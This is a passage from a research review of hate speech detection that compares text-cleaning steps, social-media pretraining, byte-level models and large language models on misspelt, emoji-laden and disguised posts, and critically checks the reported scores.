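Reimann and Dakota compared two German BERT models, DeepAI and dbmdz, on tweets from the GermEval 2019 competition, with 3,996 for training and 3,031 for testing. DeepAI was pretrained on Wikipedia, court decisions and news, and dbmdz on a wider mixture that included film subtitles and web pages. Truecasing, in the table below, restores each word's usual capitals, which matters in German because it capitalises all nouns.

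| Text | DeepAI, macro-F1 | dbmdz, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| User names replaced only | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Emoji removed | 72.7 | 69.0 |
| Emoji as words | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Hashtags split | 68.6 | 74.5 |
| Truecased | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| Emoji as words, hashtags split | 73.1 | 70.9 |
| All three (emoji as words, hashtags split, truecased) | 72.7 | 71.3 |

Splitting hashtags gave dbmdz its best score and DeepAI its worst. Reimann and Dakota attribute such differences partly to the models' tokenisers. For example, DeepAI's tokeniser split "Gestern" ("yesterday") in two when it was capitalised at the start of a sentence, while dbmdz's kept it whole. Truecasing, which restores a word's usual capitalisation, therefore had more of these splits to fix for DeepAI.

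But the hashtag result for dbmdz mostly reflects a greater tendency to flag tweets in general. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 549 test tweets before the change and 761 after it. Only 147 test tweets contained a hashtag that needed splitting, so at least 65 of the 212 extra flags were on other tweets. The new version labelled only eight more tweets correctly (2,400, up from 2,392), but macro-F1 rose by 2.6 points because the extra flags improved recall on the smaller class.

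Reimann and Dakota warn that the scores are unstable. Results changed when they trained some models from different random starting values, but they report only one run of each. A single run can't show whether a cleaning step helps, so the table is poor evidence about which steps to choose.

Their examples of individual emoji are more informative. The middle finger emoji appears in 37 test tweets, of which 35 are offensive. DeepAI caught 13 of these 35 with all three steps, and the version without the steps caught only two of those 13. The emoji's description gave the model information that its tokeniser had removed. But models trained on emoji descriptions also wrongly flagged several harmless tweets containing a winking face, and one version flagged 15.

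Replacing emoji with descriptions also caused errors with the pig face emoji. It appears in 14 test tweets, three of them offensive, but a support vector machine flagged 11 as offensive. The classifier used a dictionary of insults that included the emoji's German description, "Schweinegesicht" ("pig face"), so it treated the emoji as an insult.

The effect of converting emoji to text can also depend on the task. *Battling Hateful Content in Indic Languages HASOC '21* reports that replacing emoji with text descriptions slightly lowered scores for detecting hate, but helped sort posts into hateful, offensive and profane. The team suggests that the descriptions gave hints of sentiment and indirect abuse. In the team's tests, deleting hashtags worked better than keeping them. The paper gives no figures for these comparisons, so the differences may be as small as those in the 2023 comparison.

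### Reports of large gains

Two studies report much larger benefits. *Enhancing Hate Speech Detection* used a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text in both directions. Its accuracy was 68% with emoji deleted, 93% with emoji replaced by descriptions, and 94% with emoji embeddings.

The model could explain part of the difference. A Bi-LSTM hasn't learned from billions of words as BERT has, so it may depend more on a few strong clues. But if deleting emoji affects only the posts that contain them, accuracy can't fall by more than the percentage of posts with emoji. For accuracy to fall by 25 points, at least a quarter of the test posts would have to contain emoji, about twice the highest share in the 2023 comparison. Either an unusually large share of the posts contained emoji, or something besides the missing emoji lowered the score.

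The way researchers collect posts can also inflate such a result. If they find hateful posts by searching for certain emoji and take harmless posts from elsewhere, a model can score highly by recognising those emoji. Deleting them would then cause a large drop in performance on the test but a much smaller one on a real platform. Class sizes matter too, because if 68% of the test posts belonged to one class, a model that always chose that class would also score 68%.

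Khan, Nazar and Liu (2025), in *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu English Tweets Through Data Pre-processing*, applied ten cleaning steps followed by multilingual BERT and report an accuracy gain of about 9.12% over "previous techniques". The closest earlier system they describe is a character-level network tested on seven languages, so they changed both the model and the cleaning. The switch to a pretrained model could account for the whole gain. Separating the two effects would require running multilingual BERT on uncleaned tweets.

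The dataset is also less informative about Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters) than the title suggests. Of its roughly 32,600 tweets, 24,783 are English tweets that Davidson and colleagues labelled in 2017, and another 4,579 are Bohra and colleagues' Hindi-English tweets. Khan and colleagues merged "offensive" with "hate" in the English part, so about 75% of all the tweets count as hate, and labelling every tweet hateful would reach that accuracy. In their example of a hateful tweet, the writer complains that a political leader is useless, which isn't hate speech under the United Nations' definition.

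Neither result contradicts the finding that cleaning has small effects on BERT and RoBERTa, because a Bi-LSTM is a different kind of model and the Roman Urdu study compares different systems. For the same reason, neither is good evidence that cleaning the input to a modern detector would bring gains this large.

### How to choose preprocessing steps

The best cleaning steps depend on the model and the posts, so a developer has to test them. The following procedure avoids most of the problems above.

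1. **Match the model's pretraining format.** Lower-case text for an uncased model and keep the capitals for a cased one. Use the placeholders that the model already knows. The developers of BERTweet, for example, replaced user names and links with fixed placeholders and turned emoji into words before pretraining, so new tweets should go through the same steps. If the pretraining text was raw, start with raw text.

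2. **Change one step at a time.** Keep the training posts, test posts and settings the same, and apply the step to both training and test posts. Include a version with no optional cleaning. Without it, nobody can tell whether the whole bundle was worth using.

3. **Read what the program produced.** Count the posts that changed and look at a hundred of them. This would reveal "themes sage", "God" for "Gooood" and the pig that became an insult. It would also reveal a step that does nothing. The 2023 comparison found no emoji in Davidson and colleagues' tweets, although Kirk and colleagues found them in 7.4% of the hateful ones. The likely reason is that the public file stores emoji as numeric codes, which an emoji program doesn't recognise.

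4. **Repeat the runs.** Train each version at least five times from different random starting values and compare the averages. If the difference between two versions typically varies by one point from run to run, the average of five differences has a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45 points. A gain of 0.3 would then mean nothing, while a gain of 1.5 would deserve attention. A larger test set is needed as well, since repeated runs don't remove the luck of which posts are in it.

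5. **Score the affected posts separately.** The overall change in accuracy combines two groups:

   overall change = (share of posts affected × change on those posts) + (share unaffected × change on the others)

If a new way of handling emoji raises accuracy by five points on tweets with emoji, and 10% of tweets contain them, overall accuracy rises by only half a point. Scoring those tweets separately would show the full five points. It would also show when a gain comes from posts whose text didn't change, as with many of dbmdz's extra flags. But OLID's 860 test tweets would include only about 84 with emoji, and an accuracy of 80% on so few has a standard error of more than four points. Rotating the test set through all 14,100 tweets would give about 1,370 tweets with emoji and reduce the standard error to about one point.

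6. **Check harmless informal posts too.** A step can catch more hate simply by making the detector flag more of everything. Compare false alarms on harmless posts that contain the same emoji, hashtags or spellings, and compare versions at thresholds that flag the same number of posts.

7. **Test the final combination on new posts.** Choose the steps on validation data, then run the whole set once on posts that played no part in the choice, next to the version without optional cleaning. If the two score about the same, use the simpler one. It discards less of the post, and there is no slang dictionary or emoji list to keep up to date.

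## Does training on social media text make detectors robust?

Pretraining on social media text usually raises a detector's average score by a point or two, but there is little evidence that it helps with misspelt or disguised words. Developers can address spelling more directly by using a model that reads characters or bytes instead of word pieces, or by training on posts with altered spelling. Training on altered posts gives the largest gains on altered text, but mostly when the test posts are altered in the same ways.

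### Two ways to pretrain on tweets

In continued pretraining, developers train an already pretrained model such as RoBERTa further on unlabelled tweets. The task is still to predict hidden tokens from the rest of the text. The vocabulary normally stays the same, so the tokeniser still splits "bruhhh" into the same pieces, but the tweets contain those pieces in new contexts, from which the model can learn what they mean together. It can also learn new senses of whole words, such as "sick" as praise.

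Developers can instead train a model from scratch on tweets alone. This lets them build a new vocabulary in which common slang and abbreviations get their own tokens. But the model starts without anything RoBERTa learned from books, news and web pages, so it needs far more tweets.

*TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) compared both methods with an unchanged RoBERTa. Both methods used the same 60 million English tweets (3.6 GB), and all three models were then fine-tuned on labelled tweets. The table gives average macro-F1 over three runs on OLID and on HatEval, a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech against women and immigrants.

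| Model | OLID, test | HatEval, validation | HatEval, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 79.5 | 76.5 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa, continued on tweets | 80.5 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| RoBERTa design, tweets only | 77.1 | 74.3 | 46.9 |

Continued pretraining added one point on offensive language, which is within the normal variation between runs. It added 5.7 points on HatEval's test set, but probably not mainly because the model handled informal text better. On the validation tweets, which are presumably just as informal, the gain was only 1.3 points. All three models scored at least 25 points lower on the test tweets than on the validation tweets. Barbieri and colleagues attribute this drop to a change of topics, because the two sets come from different periods. The extra pretraining may therefore have helped the model more with new topics than with slang or spelling. An older neural network, which used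 only word embeddings from the same 60 million tweets, scored 52.6 on the test set.

A vocabulary built from tweets also made little difference to how the text was split, producing an average of 36.0 tokens per HatEval tweet compared with 38.6 for RoBERTa's ordinary tokeniser. Adding words to an existing vocabulary has no clear benefit either. It lowered BERTweet's scores in Kolla and colleagues' experiment with slang dictionaries. In *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation*, Desai, Kewalramani and Mandal (2025) added slang and altered spellings to BERT's vocabulary and report competitive results. But they also dropped a quarter of the training examples, so the result doesn't show what the new tokens contributed.

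### BERTweet

Sixty million tweets may be too few to train a model from scratch. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) trained *BERTweet* on 850 million tweets, or 80 GB of text, with a new vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. They left out retweets and any tweet with fewer than 10 or more than 64 words, so the training data contained no very short replies.

BERTweet scored an F1 of 74.6 on irony detection, compared with 71.0 for a RoBERTa model of the same design. On sentiment, its average recall was 73.2, compared with 71.6 for RoBERTa. It was also better at labelling parts of speech and finding names in tweets. RoBERTa was trained on twice as much text, so the amount of training text can't explain these gains, which are some of the best evidence that the kind of text matters.

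*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) lists a score of 56.4 for BERTweet's best run on HatEval's test set, only about a point above the best run of RoBERTa with continued pretraining (55.5). Nguyen and colleagues didn't test BERTweet on hate speech.

### HateBERT

Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) built HateBERT by continuing BERT's pretraining, with its vocabulary unchanged, on 1.48 million comments from Reddit communities that the site had banned for abusive content. Only about one comment in six contained a word from their list of offensive terms, but the training still changed the model's predictions. BERT's suggestions for the gap in "Women are ___" included "excluded" and "encouraged", while HateBERT's were insults.

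They then fine-tuned both models on three sets of labelled tweets. AbusEval has the same tweets as OLID but doesn't label swearing as abuse if it isn't aimed at anyone. The table gives average macro-F1 over five runs.

| Dataset | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|
| OLID (offensive language) | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| AbusEval (abuse of a person or group) | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| HatEval (hate speech) | 0.480 | 0.516 |

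HateBERT's gain on OLID is within the variation between runs, and both models did badly on HatEval. On HatEval's hateful class, BERT's F1 score was 0.633 and HateBERT's was 0.645. Together with the macro-F1 scores, these imply that both models caught about 98% of the hateful tweets, but BERT wrongly flagged about 80% of the harmless ones and HateBERT about 76%. HateBERT therefore did better only by raising slightly fewer false alarms, and neither model would be usable on a platform.

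The choice of labelled tweets for fine-tuning affected scores more than training on Reddit comments did. BERT fine-tuned on AbusEval scored 0.611 on HatEval, 13 points more than BERT fine-tuned on HatEval's own training tweets. HateBERT also lost its advantage over BERT in some of these cross-dataset tests. When both were fine-tuned on HatEval, HateBERT scored 0.543 on OLID and BERT scored 0.572.

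### Later comparisons

In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) compared BERT, HateBERT and BERTweet on seven English datasets. They fine-tuned one layer at a time, with three random starting values for each layer. Averaged over the datasets, the best macro-F1 was 0.828 for BERT, 0.833 for HateBERT and 0.839 for BERTweet. They question whether specialised models are worthwhile, since an ordinary BERT with a larger final classifier often did as well.

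BERTweet's largest leads over BERT were 2.7 points on a dataset that people wrote for research and 2.1 points on one that an LLM generated. On the five datasets of real posts, its lead was between 0.1 and 1.5 points. If BERTweet's advantage came from familiarity with informal posts, its lead should be largest on social media posts. BERTweet also uses RoBERTa's improved training procedure, which could account for much of its lead. The comparison might understate BERTweet's strengths, though, because Masud and colleagues removed emoji and punctuation from the posts.

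They also tested 84 versions of RoBERTa saved at successive stages of pretraining. Hate speech detection usually peaked at about the second version. They suggest that a model that hasn't fully learned standard English may handle noisy text better. But the same early peak appeared on the LLM-generated dataset, which should contain far fewer misspellings, so the peak may have another cause.

None of these four studies reports separate scores for posts with misspellings, slang or emoji. The gains are averages over all posts, so most of the improvement could have come from posts in ordinary English. NoisyHate provides more direct evidence, which is discouraging because the model that lost at least 35.8 points there was a RoBERTa fine-tuned on tweets.

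### Models that read characters or bytes

Character-level and byte-level models have no word pieces to split, but they are slower because they process each post as a much longer sequence. Lees and colleagues, who worked on Perspective at Jigsaw and Google Research, used a design called Charformer to reduce this cost:

1. The model receives the post as a string of bytes.
2. At each position, it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes.
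3. A small scoring layer gives each block a weight, and the model mixes the blocks according to those weights.
4. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence.

Charformer's scoring layer keeps learning during fine-tuning, so the model can change how it groups letters, whereas a conventional tokeniser stays fixed once built. Lees and colleagues pretrained the model on equal parts web pages and text from a collection of 4.6 billion online comments and messages, then fine-tuned it on 38 million labelled comments.

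To test altered text, they took English comments and replaced between 10% and 50% of the letters at random with lookalike characters, or sometimes dropped a vowel. They compared the byte-level model with mT5-small (a multilingual model pretrained on web pages), an older version of Perspective, and a BERT model pretrained on the same collection of comments. All four scored similarly on the unaltered comments. The byte-level model did best at every level of alteration, although its accuracy fell too. The BERT model was also pretrained on comments, so that training can't explain the whole lead.

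Lees and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on comments with 30% of the letters altered. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The byte-level model recovered its original AUC of 86.0%, and mT5-small reached 84.5%, about two points below its original score. After this training, the byte-level model was only 1.5 points ahead. The test altered letters at random throughout each comment, which is different from disguising one decisive word.

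The results on other text were mixed:

- **Ordinary English comments.** The byte-level model's AUC was 97.7%, slightly below the 98.2% of the BERT model pretrained on comments.
- **HatEval tweets.** A larger byte-level model had a macro-F1 of 55.1 without any training on HatEval. A version of mT5 of about the same size scored 57.7, which is higher than BERTweet's best run with such training.
- **Emoji.** After further training on the examples from HatemojiBuild, the larger model was right on 90.8% of HatemojiCheck's cases, compared with 87.9% for Kirk and colleagues' best model.

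In December 2021, Jigsaw began using the larger model for ten new languages in Perspective. The launch didn't change the English service, so the byte-level design may not have contributed to Perspective's relatively good results on NoisyHate, which seem to date from about 2022.

Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw stopped handling new usage requests in February. Existing customers can still use it as of early December 2026, but once it closes, researchers will be unable to repeat earlier tests or check how it has changed.

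### SWE2: adding letters and sounds

A detector can also keep its word-level model and add information about spelling. *SWE2* (Mou, Ye and Lee, 2020) picks out the word most likely to determine the label, usually the most emotional one. It creates one embedding from that word's letters and another from its predicted pronunciation, and uses BERT embeddings for the words before and after it. A respelling such as "skool" for "school" has different letters but sounds nearly the same, so the pronunciation could help the model recognise it.

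Mou and colleagues trained SWE2 only on ordinary spelling. For the test, a program altered one word in a given share of the messages, both hateful and harmless, by swapping, deleting or replacing letters. If a message contained any words from a list of hateful terms, the program altered one of those. The table shows macro-F1 as a percentage.

| Messages altered | SWE2 | SWE2 without letters and sounds | Best older network |
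|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| Half | 93.4 | 92.3 | 88.7 |
| All | 90.2 | Not given | 78.3 |

SWE2 did much better than the older network, but the middle column suggests that the letters and sounds weren't the reason for its robustness. Without them, the system's score didn't drop when half of the messages contained an altered word. This version receives only the words around the chosen one, so changing the chosen word usually has no effect on it. If its score stayed near 92.3 with every message altered, it would beat the full system.

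The surrounding words are so informative partly because the dataset is easy. About 87% of the harmless messages are random tweets from which Mou and colleagues removed anything with hateful keywords or negative sentiment. Most of the hateful messages came from keyword searches. SWE2 caught 99.1% of the hateful messages with one listed hateful word, but only 69.0% of those with none. On a platform where harmless posts can also be angry, the surrounding words would help much less.

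### Training on altered posts

Developers can teach a detector altered spellings by putting them in its training data. A program changes some words in a labelled post, keeps the label, and adds the new version to the training set or uses it to replace the original. Sperduti and Moreo also describe a method that doesn't create any misspelt words. It shifts the numbers that represent the input in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

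total loss = loss on the original input + loss on the shifted input

Training on altered posts works very well when the test posts are altered in the same ways. In Lee and colleagues' Korean study, it recovered about 36 of the 41 points that XLM-R had lost on altered sentences and slightly raised the score on ordinary ones. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) also reports better accuracy on clean text after part of the offensive training text was replaced with altered versions. The paper contrasts this with earlier research in which training for robustness reduced accuracy on clean text. Two studies are too few to rule out such a loss, especially on harmless posts with unusual spellings.

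The method helps much less against alterations chosen to fool the model. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) tested BERT on sentiment classification. Swapping two letters at the most damaging place in each sentence cut accuracy from 90.3% to 64.1%, and training on such examples raised it only to 69.2%. Presumably the swaps that fooled the retrained model differed from those it had learned. Adding a separate program that guessed the intended words before classification raised accuracy to 88.3%. When the alterations were added letters, accuracy was 78.0% with this program and 50.0% with training on altered examples.

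Training on misspellings generated by a program may also prepare a detector poorly for the ones people write. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) searched 34 million news comments for altered spellings of offensive words that several programs could generate. Only 7.1% of the spellings from TextBugger, the program behind SWE2's test, appeared in the comments, and for two other programs the figure was less than 0.3%. Of the spellings that Le and colleagues had collected from people's posts, 55.7% appeared. A detector trained on a program's output could therefore be trained largely on spellings that people almost never use, and miss common ones.

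Le and colleagues also trained BERT on the spellings they collected. Its precision on human-written alterations was 3% to 14% higher than Perspective's. This shows that training on human spellings can help, but Perspective differs from BERT in many other ways. To find out whether human spellings are better training data than artificial ones, researchers would need to train the same model on equal numbers of each and test both versions on new human spellings.

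### More data, or more informal data?

Extra pretraining on tweets gives a model more text overall as well as more informal text. Researchers could separate the two effects by training another copy of the model on the same amount of extra news or web text. Neither the TweetEval nor the HateBERT experiments included such a copy, so part of their gains could come from longer training. BERTweet is stronger evidence for the value of informal text because it beat a model of the same design trained on more text, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't test either model on hate speech detection.

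Labels can matter more than either. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) fine-tuned an ordinary BERT on one of three hate speech datasets and tested it on another, in all six combinations. They then trained it further on posts from the new dataset, using labels from different sources.

| Further training on posts from the new dataset | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.672 |
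| BERT's own predictions as labels | 0.647 |
| Confident predictions from Llama 3 as labels | 0.861 |
| LLM or BERT predictions plus 2,000 human labels | 0.914 |

Training on more posts from the new dataset didn't help when BERT generated the labels itself, but it helped greatly when the labels were better. The last figure is slightly inflated because it uses the best of several methods for each combination, chosen using the test results. Some of the gain also comes from learning the new dataset's definition of hate speech rather than its writing style.

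Adding labelled posts without regard to their source seems to help less. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a comparison of 38 models, reports that RoBERTa's accuracy was 91.5% on a dataset of about 48,000 posts, 91.9% on one of about 267,000 and 90.7% on one of about 452,000. The datasets also differ in class balance and cleaning, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no large gain from size alone.

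The best remedy depends on which of the four causes of error is responsible.

| Cause of error | Most promising remedy | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Split tokens | A byte-level model | Its lead was small once a subword model had also trained on altered text |
| Words or senses rare in pretraining | Continued pretraining on similar posts | Nobody in these studies scored posts with slang separately |
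| Gaps in the labelled data | Labelled posts from the platform, plus altered copies that use people's own spellings | New disguises may differ from those in training |
| Wrong or biased labels | New labels from people who know the dialect or slang | They cost more, and people may still disagree |

More pretraining won't correct biased labels, and text from abusive communities can add other biases. Caselli and colleagues describe HateBERT as intrinsically biased and advise against using detectors built on it without human supervision.

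## Do large language models cope better?

Large language models generally score higher than older detectors on altered text, but the alterations lower both groups' scores by similar amounts. The hardest test was a 2025 study of disguised insults that people had posted on a Chinese platform, in which the top-scoring of seven LLMs missed nearly half of the offensive posts. Studies of newer models rarely report separate scores for informal posts, so it is unclear how much these models have improved on them.

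LLMs have two advantages over BERT. Their training data is much broader, so it probably included more slang, emoji and respellings. A developer can also put a platform's rules or a glossary in the prompt, so adding a new code word takes minutes and requires no newly labeled data. But LLMs still process text as subword tokens, their training data ends at some date, and rewording the prompt can change the answer.

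Models can miss hate speech on new topics for reasons other than outdated training data. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on hate connected with recent events. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 3% of the hateful posts about face masks and 1% of those about the US Capitol riot. The model came out in 2025, so its training data very likely included plenty of text about these events from 2020 and 2021. More likely, the model applied a narrower definition of hate speech than the dataset did, since people who wear masks aren't an identity group. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 540 LLM-written examples raised its F1 on these topics from 61.0% to 76.7%, perhaps mostly by teaching it what the dataset counts as hate.

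### ToxiCloakCN, a test from 2024

Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a writer can swap one for another and readers can still work out the sentence by sound. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, tested how LLMs handle this:

1. They took 2,293 offensive sentences containing a listed swear word from an existing dataset of Chinese posts, and 2,289 harmless ones. They preferred harmless sentences that also contained a listed word.
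2. In one copy, a program replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence with characters that sound the same.
3. In another copy, a program replaced words with emoji at the same rate. If no emoji matched a word's meaning, it used one whose Chinese name sounded similar.

GPT-4o labelled the sentences without fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller LLMs on COLD, a separate dataset of offensive Chinese, and compared them with a BERT detector also trained on COLD. They wrote six prompts, with the question in English or Chinese and the sentence in Chinese characters, in pinyin (the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters) or in both. The table gives macro-F1 for the prompt with the question in Chinese and the sentence in characters only.

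| Model | Original | Sound-alikes | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT detector (no prompt) | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

GPT-4o had the highest score in every column but lost the most from sound-alikes, 6.9 points compared with BERT's 4.3. The three smaller LLMs are a fairer comparison with BERT because they learned from the same labels. They scored eight or nine points higher than BERT on sound-alikes but only about three higher on emoji, where BERT lost only one point.

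The language of the question sometimes made a large difference. GPT-4o scored 0.621 on the emoji sentences when the question was in English, 13 points lower than when it was in Chinese, but on sound-alikes it scored less than two points lower in English. A right answer also didn't always mean the model had worked out the original words. GPT-4o correctly called one altered sentence offensive, but in its explanation it misread a respelled phrase as a reference to domestic violence.

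A determined writer might cause larger losses, because the programs didn't target the word that mattered most. But replacing nearly a third of the characters can destroy information. Xiao and colleagues chose 30% to keep the sentences readable but didn't measure how well people could label them. The results are mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced all five.

### Disguises that people wrote

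A dictionary produces only predictable substitutions. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 posts from the social network RedNote in which users had replaced words with characters, letters or digits that sound similar. Half of the posts are offensive. The harmless half contains wordplay and typing errors, so a detector can't succeed by flagging every odd spelling, as it could on NoisyHate.

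OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest F1, at 0.672. It caught 136 of the 250 offensive posts and wrongly flagged 19 harmless ones. GPT-4o caught 109 and wrongly flagged six. F1 is a poor summary here, since a program that flagged all 500 posts would score 0.667. These models didn't treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse, and most of their mistakes were offensive posts they failed to flag.

Replacements with other Chinese characters were the hardest. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.574 on them and 0.891 on replacements with Latin letters. Latin letters stand out in a Chinese sentence, whereas a different Chinese character can produce an ordinary sentence. One post literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like an insult, and GPT-4o explained it as a plain description.

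### What newer models have and haven't faced

Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, ran functional tests in eight languages of Southeast Asia, including Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1 in all eight, between 80% and 89%. Ng and colleagues call the slang tests the hardest, but the lowest scores in their discussion of individual tests are for posts that quote hate speech to condemn it.

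Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned nine open models on social media posts. Seven improved on Singlish, but seven got worse on Mandarin. The score of Google's Gemma rose from 74.5% to 86.2% on Singlish, overtaking o3's, but fell from 77.0% to 65.0% on Mandarin. The Mandarin tests include respellings and split characters, and the researchers suggest that the training posts contained too few of these. That is plausible, but the overall scores aren't enough to tell whether the altered sentences caused the drop.

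For most kinds of non-standard text, the available scores come from older models or from tests that mix it with ordinary text.

| Kind of text | Test | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | Wang and Song, four LLMs, September 2026 | Balanced accuracy of 95–97% on all of HateCheck | No separate score for altered spelling |
| Sound-alikes | Guo and colleagues, o3-mini, 2025 | F1 of 0.672 | Chinese only, 500 posts |
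| Emoji | Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4o, 2024 | Macro-F1 of 0.754 | Old model, substitutions made by a program |
| Slang | Ng and colleagues, o3, 2026 | F1 of 80–89% on all tests | Slang is only one part of the tests |
| Mixed languages | Das and colleagues, 19 LLMs, 2026 | Most below 50% on toxicity | Doubtful data and scoring |

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may do much better, but scores for GPT-4o or o3-mini can't show by how much.

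### Do extra instructions or information help?

Guo and colleagues gave the same 500 posts to the same models with different prompts. In one version the model had to reason step by step before answering. In another it received the post in pinyin as well as in characters. The table shows how many of the 250 offensive posts each model caught and how many of the 250 harmless ones it flagged.

| Prompt | GPT-4o: caught, wrongly flagged | F1 | Qwen2.5-32B: caught, wrongly flagged | F1 |
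|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 109, 6 | 0.597 | 131, 37 | 0.627 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 93, 6 | 0.533 | 101, 20 | 0.545 |
| With pinyin | 125, 9 | 0.651 | 145, 39 | 0.668 |

Guo and colleagues found that asking for reasoning steps lowered F1 in all five models they tried it on. The steps gave the models more chances to analyse the harmless literal words without leading them back to the words these had replaced. Models trained to reason may be different, since the two in this test, O3-mini and QwQ-32B, had the highest F1 with no extra information. But their prompts also included a definition of offensive language and used a different format, which could explain their lead.

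Pinyin helped both models a little, since writing out the pronunciation makes sound-alikes look similar. GPT-4o labelled 13 more posts correctly overall and Qwen 12 more. Xiao and colleagues had concluded that pinyin made detection worse, and it did for their three smaller models when the question was in Chinese. But in their results GPT-4o improved on sound-alikes, from 0.727 to 0.741, and got worse on the original sentences, from 0.796 to 0.763. If those changes held on a platform, adding pinyin to every post would improve accuracy overall only if more than about 70% of posts were disguised. It makes more sense to add it only to posts that already look suspicious, though a sentence about a sheltered building wouldn't look suspicious.

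Giving a model a definition of hate speech has mixed effects. Wang and Song ran the same 2,947 HateCheck cases with and without the benchmark's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics but doesn't mention immigration status. Without the definition, Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups. With it, the gap was 6.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In 13 cases that Hy4 had caught without the definition but missed with it, Hy4's output gave the reason that immigrants weren't on the list. A written policy can therefore create new gaps if its list is incomplete. In Chance and Chang's test on reclaimed slurs, definitions also helped some systems and harmed others.

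Another approach is to restore the original words before classifying the post. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) does this for Chinese by linking characters that sound alike, looking for listed toxic words among the possible readings, and using a language model to filter the candidates. This might work well on ToxiCloakCN, where the substitutions came from a dictionary, but the looser sound-alikes on RedNote would be harder to link. The method also can't restore an insult that isn't on its list of toxic words.

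Rewriting can also remove hostility. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) translated Spanish posts into English with Google Translate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It attributes 61 errors to regional slang and idioms, which the translation had often softened. It calls these about 3% of the model's errors, but its counts and percentages for two models and two languages all imply a total of roughly 2,040, which looks more like the number of test posts. If so, slang contributed to errors on about 3% of all the Spanish test posts.

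Retrieving slang definitions is promising but has less evidence behind it. A program would look up unfamiliar words in a post and add their definitions to the prompt. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies, only six of which combined an LLM with structured knowledge of any kind. A fair test would run one model with and without the definitions, on hateful and harmless posts that use the same slang. The harmless posts matter because a definition of a word's hateful sense could lead the model to flag its ordinary uses.

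### LLMs, moderation models and encoders on the same posts

Some companies offer models built specifically for moderation. Chance and Chang point out that Meta's Llama Guard 3 applies a fixed list of hazards, while Google's ShieldGemma checks a post against a policy the user supplies with it.

Zhang and colleagues ran LLMs, moderation models and encoders on four datasets. Three contain human-written posts from Twitter, Gab, YouTube and Reddit, and the fourth contains LLM-generated text. The table gives each model's average F1 on the three human-written datasets, its speed and its cost. The costs per million posts are calculated from the paper's speeds and total costs, assuming the totals cover about 71,000 posts. Local models ran on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

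| Model | Type | Average F1 | Posts per second | Cost per million posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted LLM | 78.5 | 13 | $7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompted LLM | 78.4 | 17 | 17 processor-hours |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Prompted LLM | 77.7 | 5 | $380 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | Encoder | 77.1 | 3,000 | 0.1 processor-hours |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted LLM | 76.6 | 5 | $18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuned LLM | 76.3 | 50 | 5.6 processor-hours |
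| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompted LLM | 75.2 | 5 | $1,600 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Encoder | 73.7 | 520 | 0.5 processor-hours |
| Llama Guard 3 | Moderation model | 70.6 | 5 | 53 processor-hours |
| OpenAI Moderation | Moderation model | 70.1 | 20 | $1 |

The best LLMs scored less than two points higher than Cardiff-RoBERTa. That encoder was pretrained on tweets and fine-tuned on 13 hate speech datasets, which may overlap with the test data, so its score could be too high. Comparing the LLM Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa is fairer because both were trained on the same 67,000 LLM-written examples. Llama scored 2.6 points higher but processed about a tenth as many posts per second.

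*Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) also found a small gap on posts from Gab and Reddit. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b classified 91.9% of them correctly and RoBERTa 91.0%. RoBERTa had the higher AUC, which measures how well a model ranks posts (0.949 against 0.911), but the two figures may not be comparable. gpt-oss's AUC is almost identical to its macro-F1, as one would expect if it was computed not from scores but from yes-or-no answers, which can't rank posts that got the same answer.

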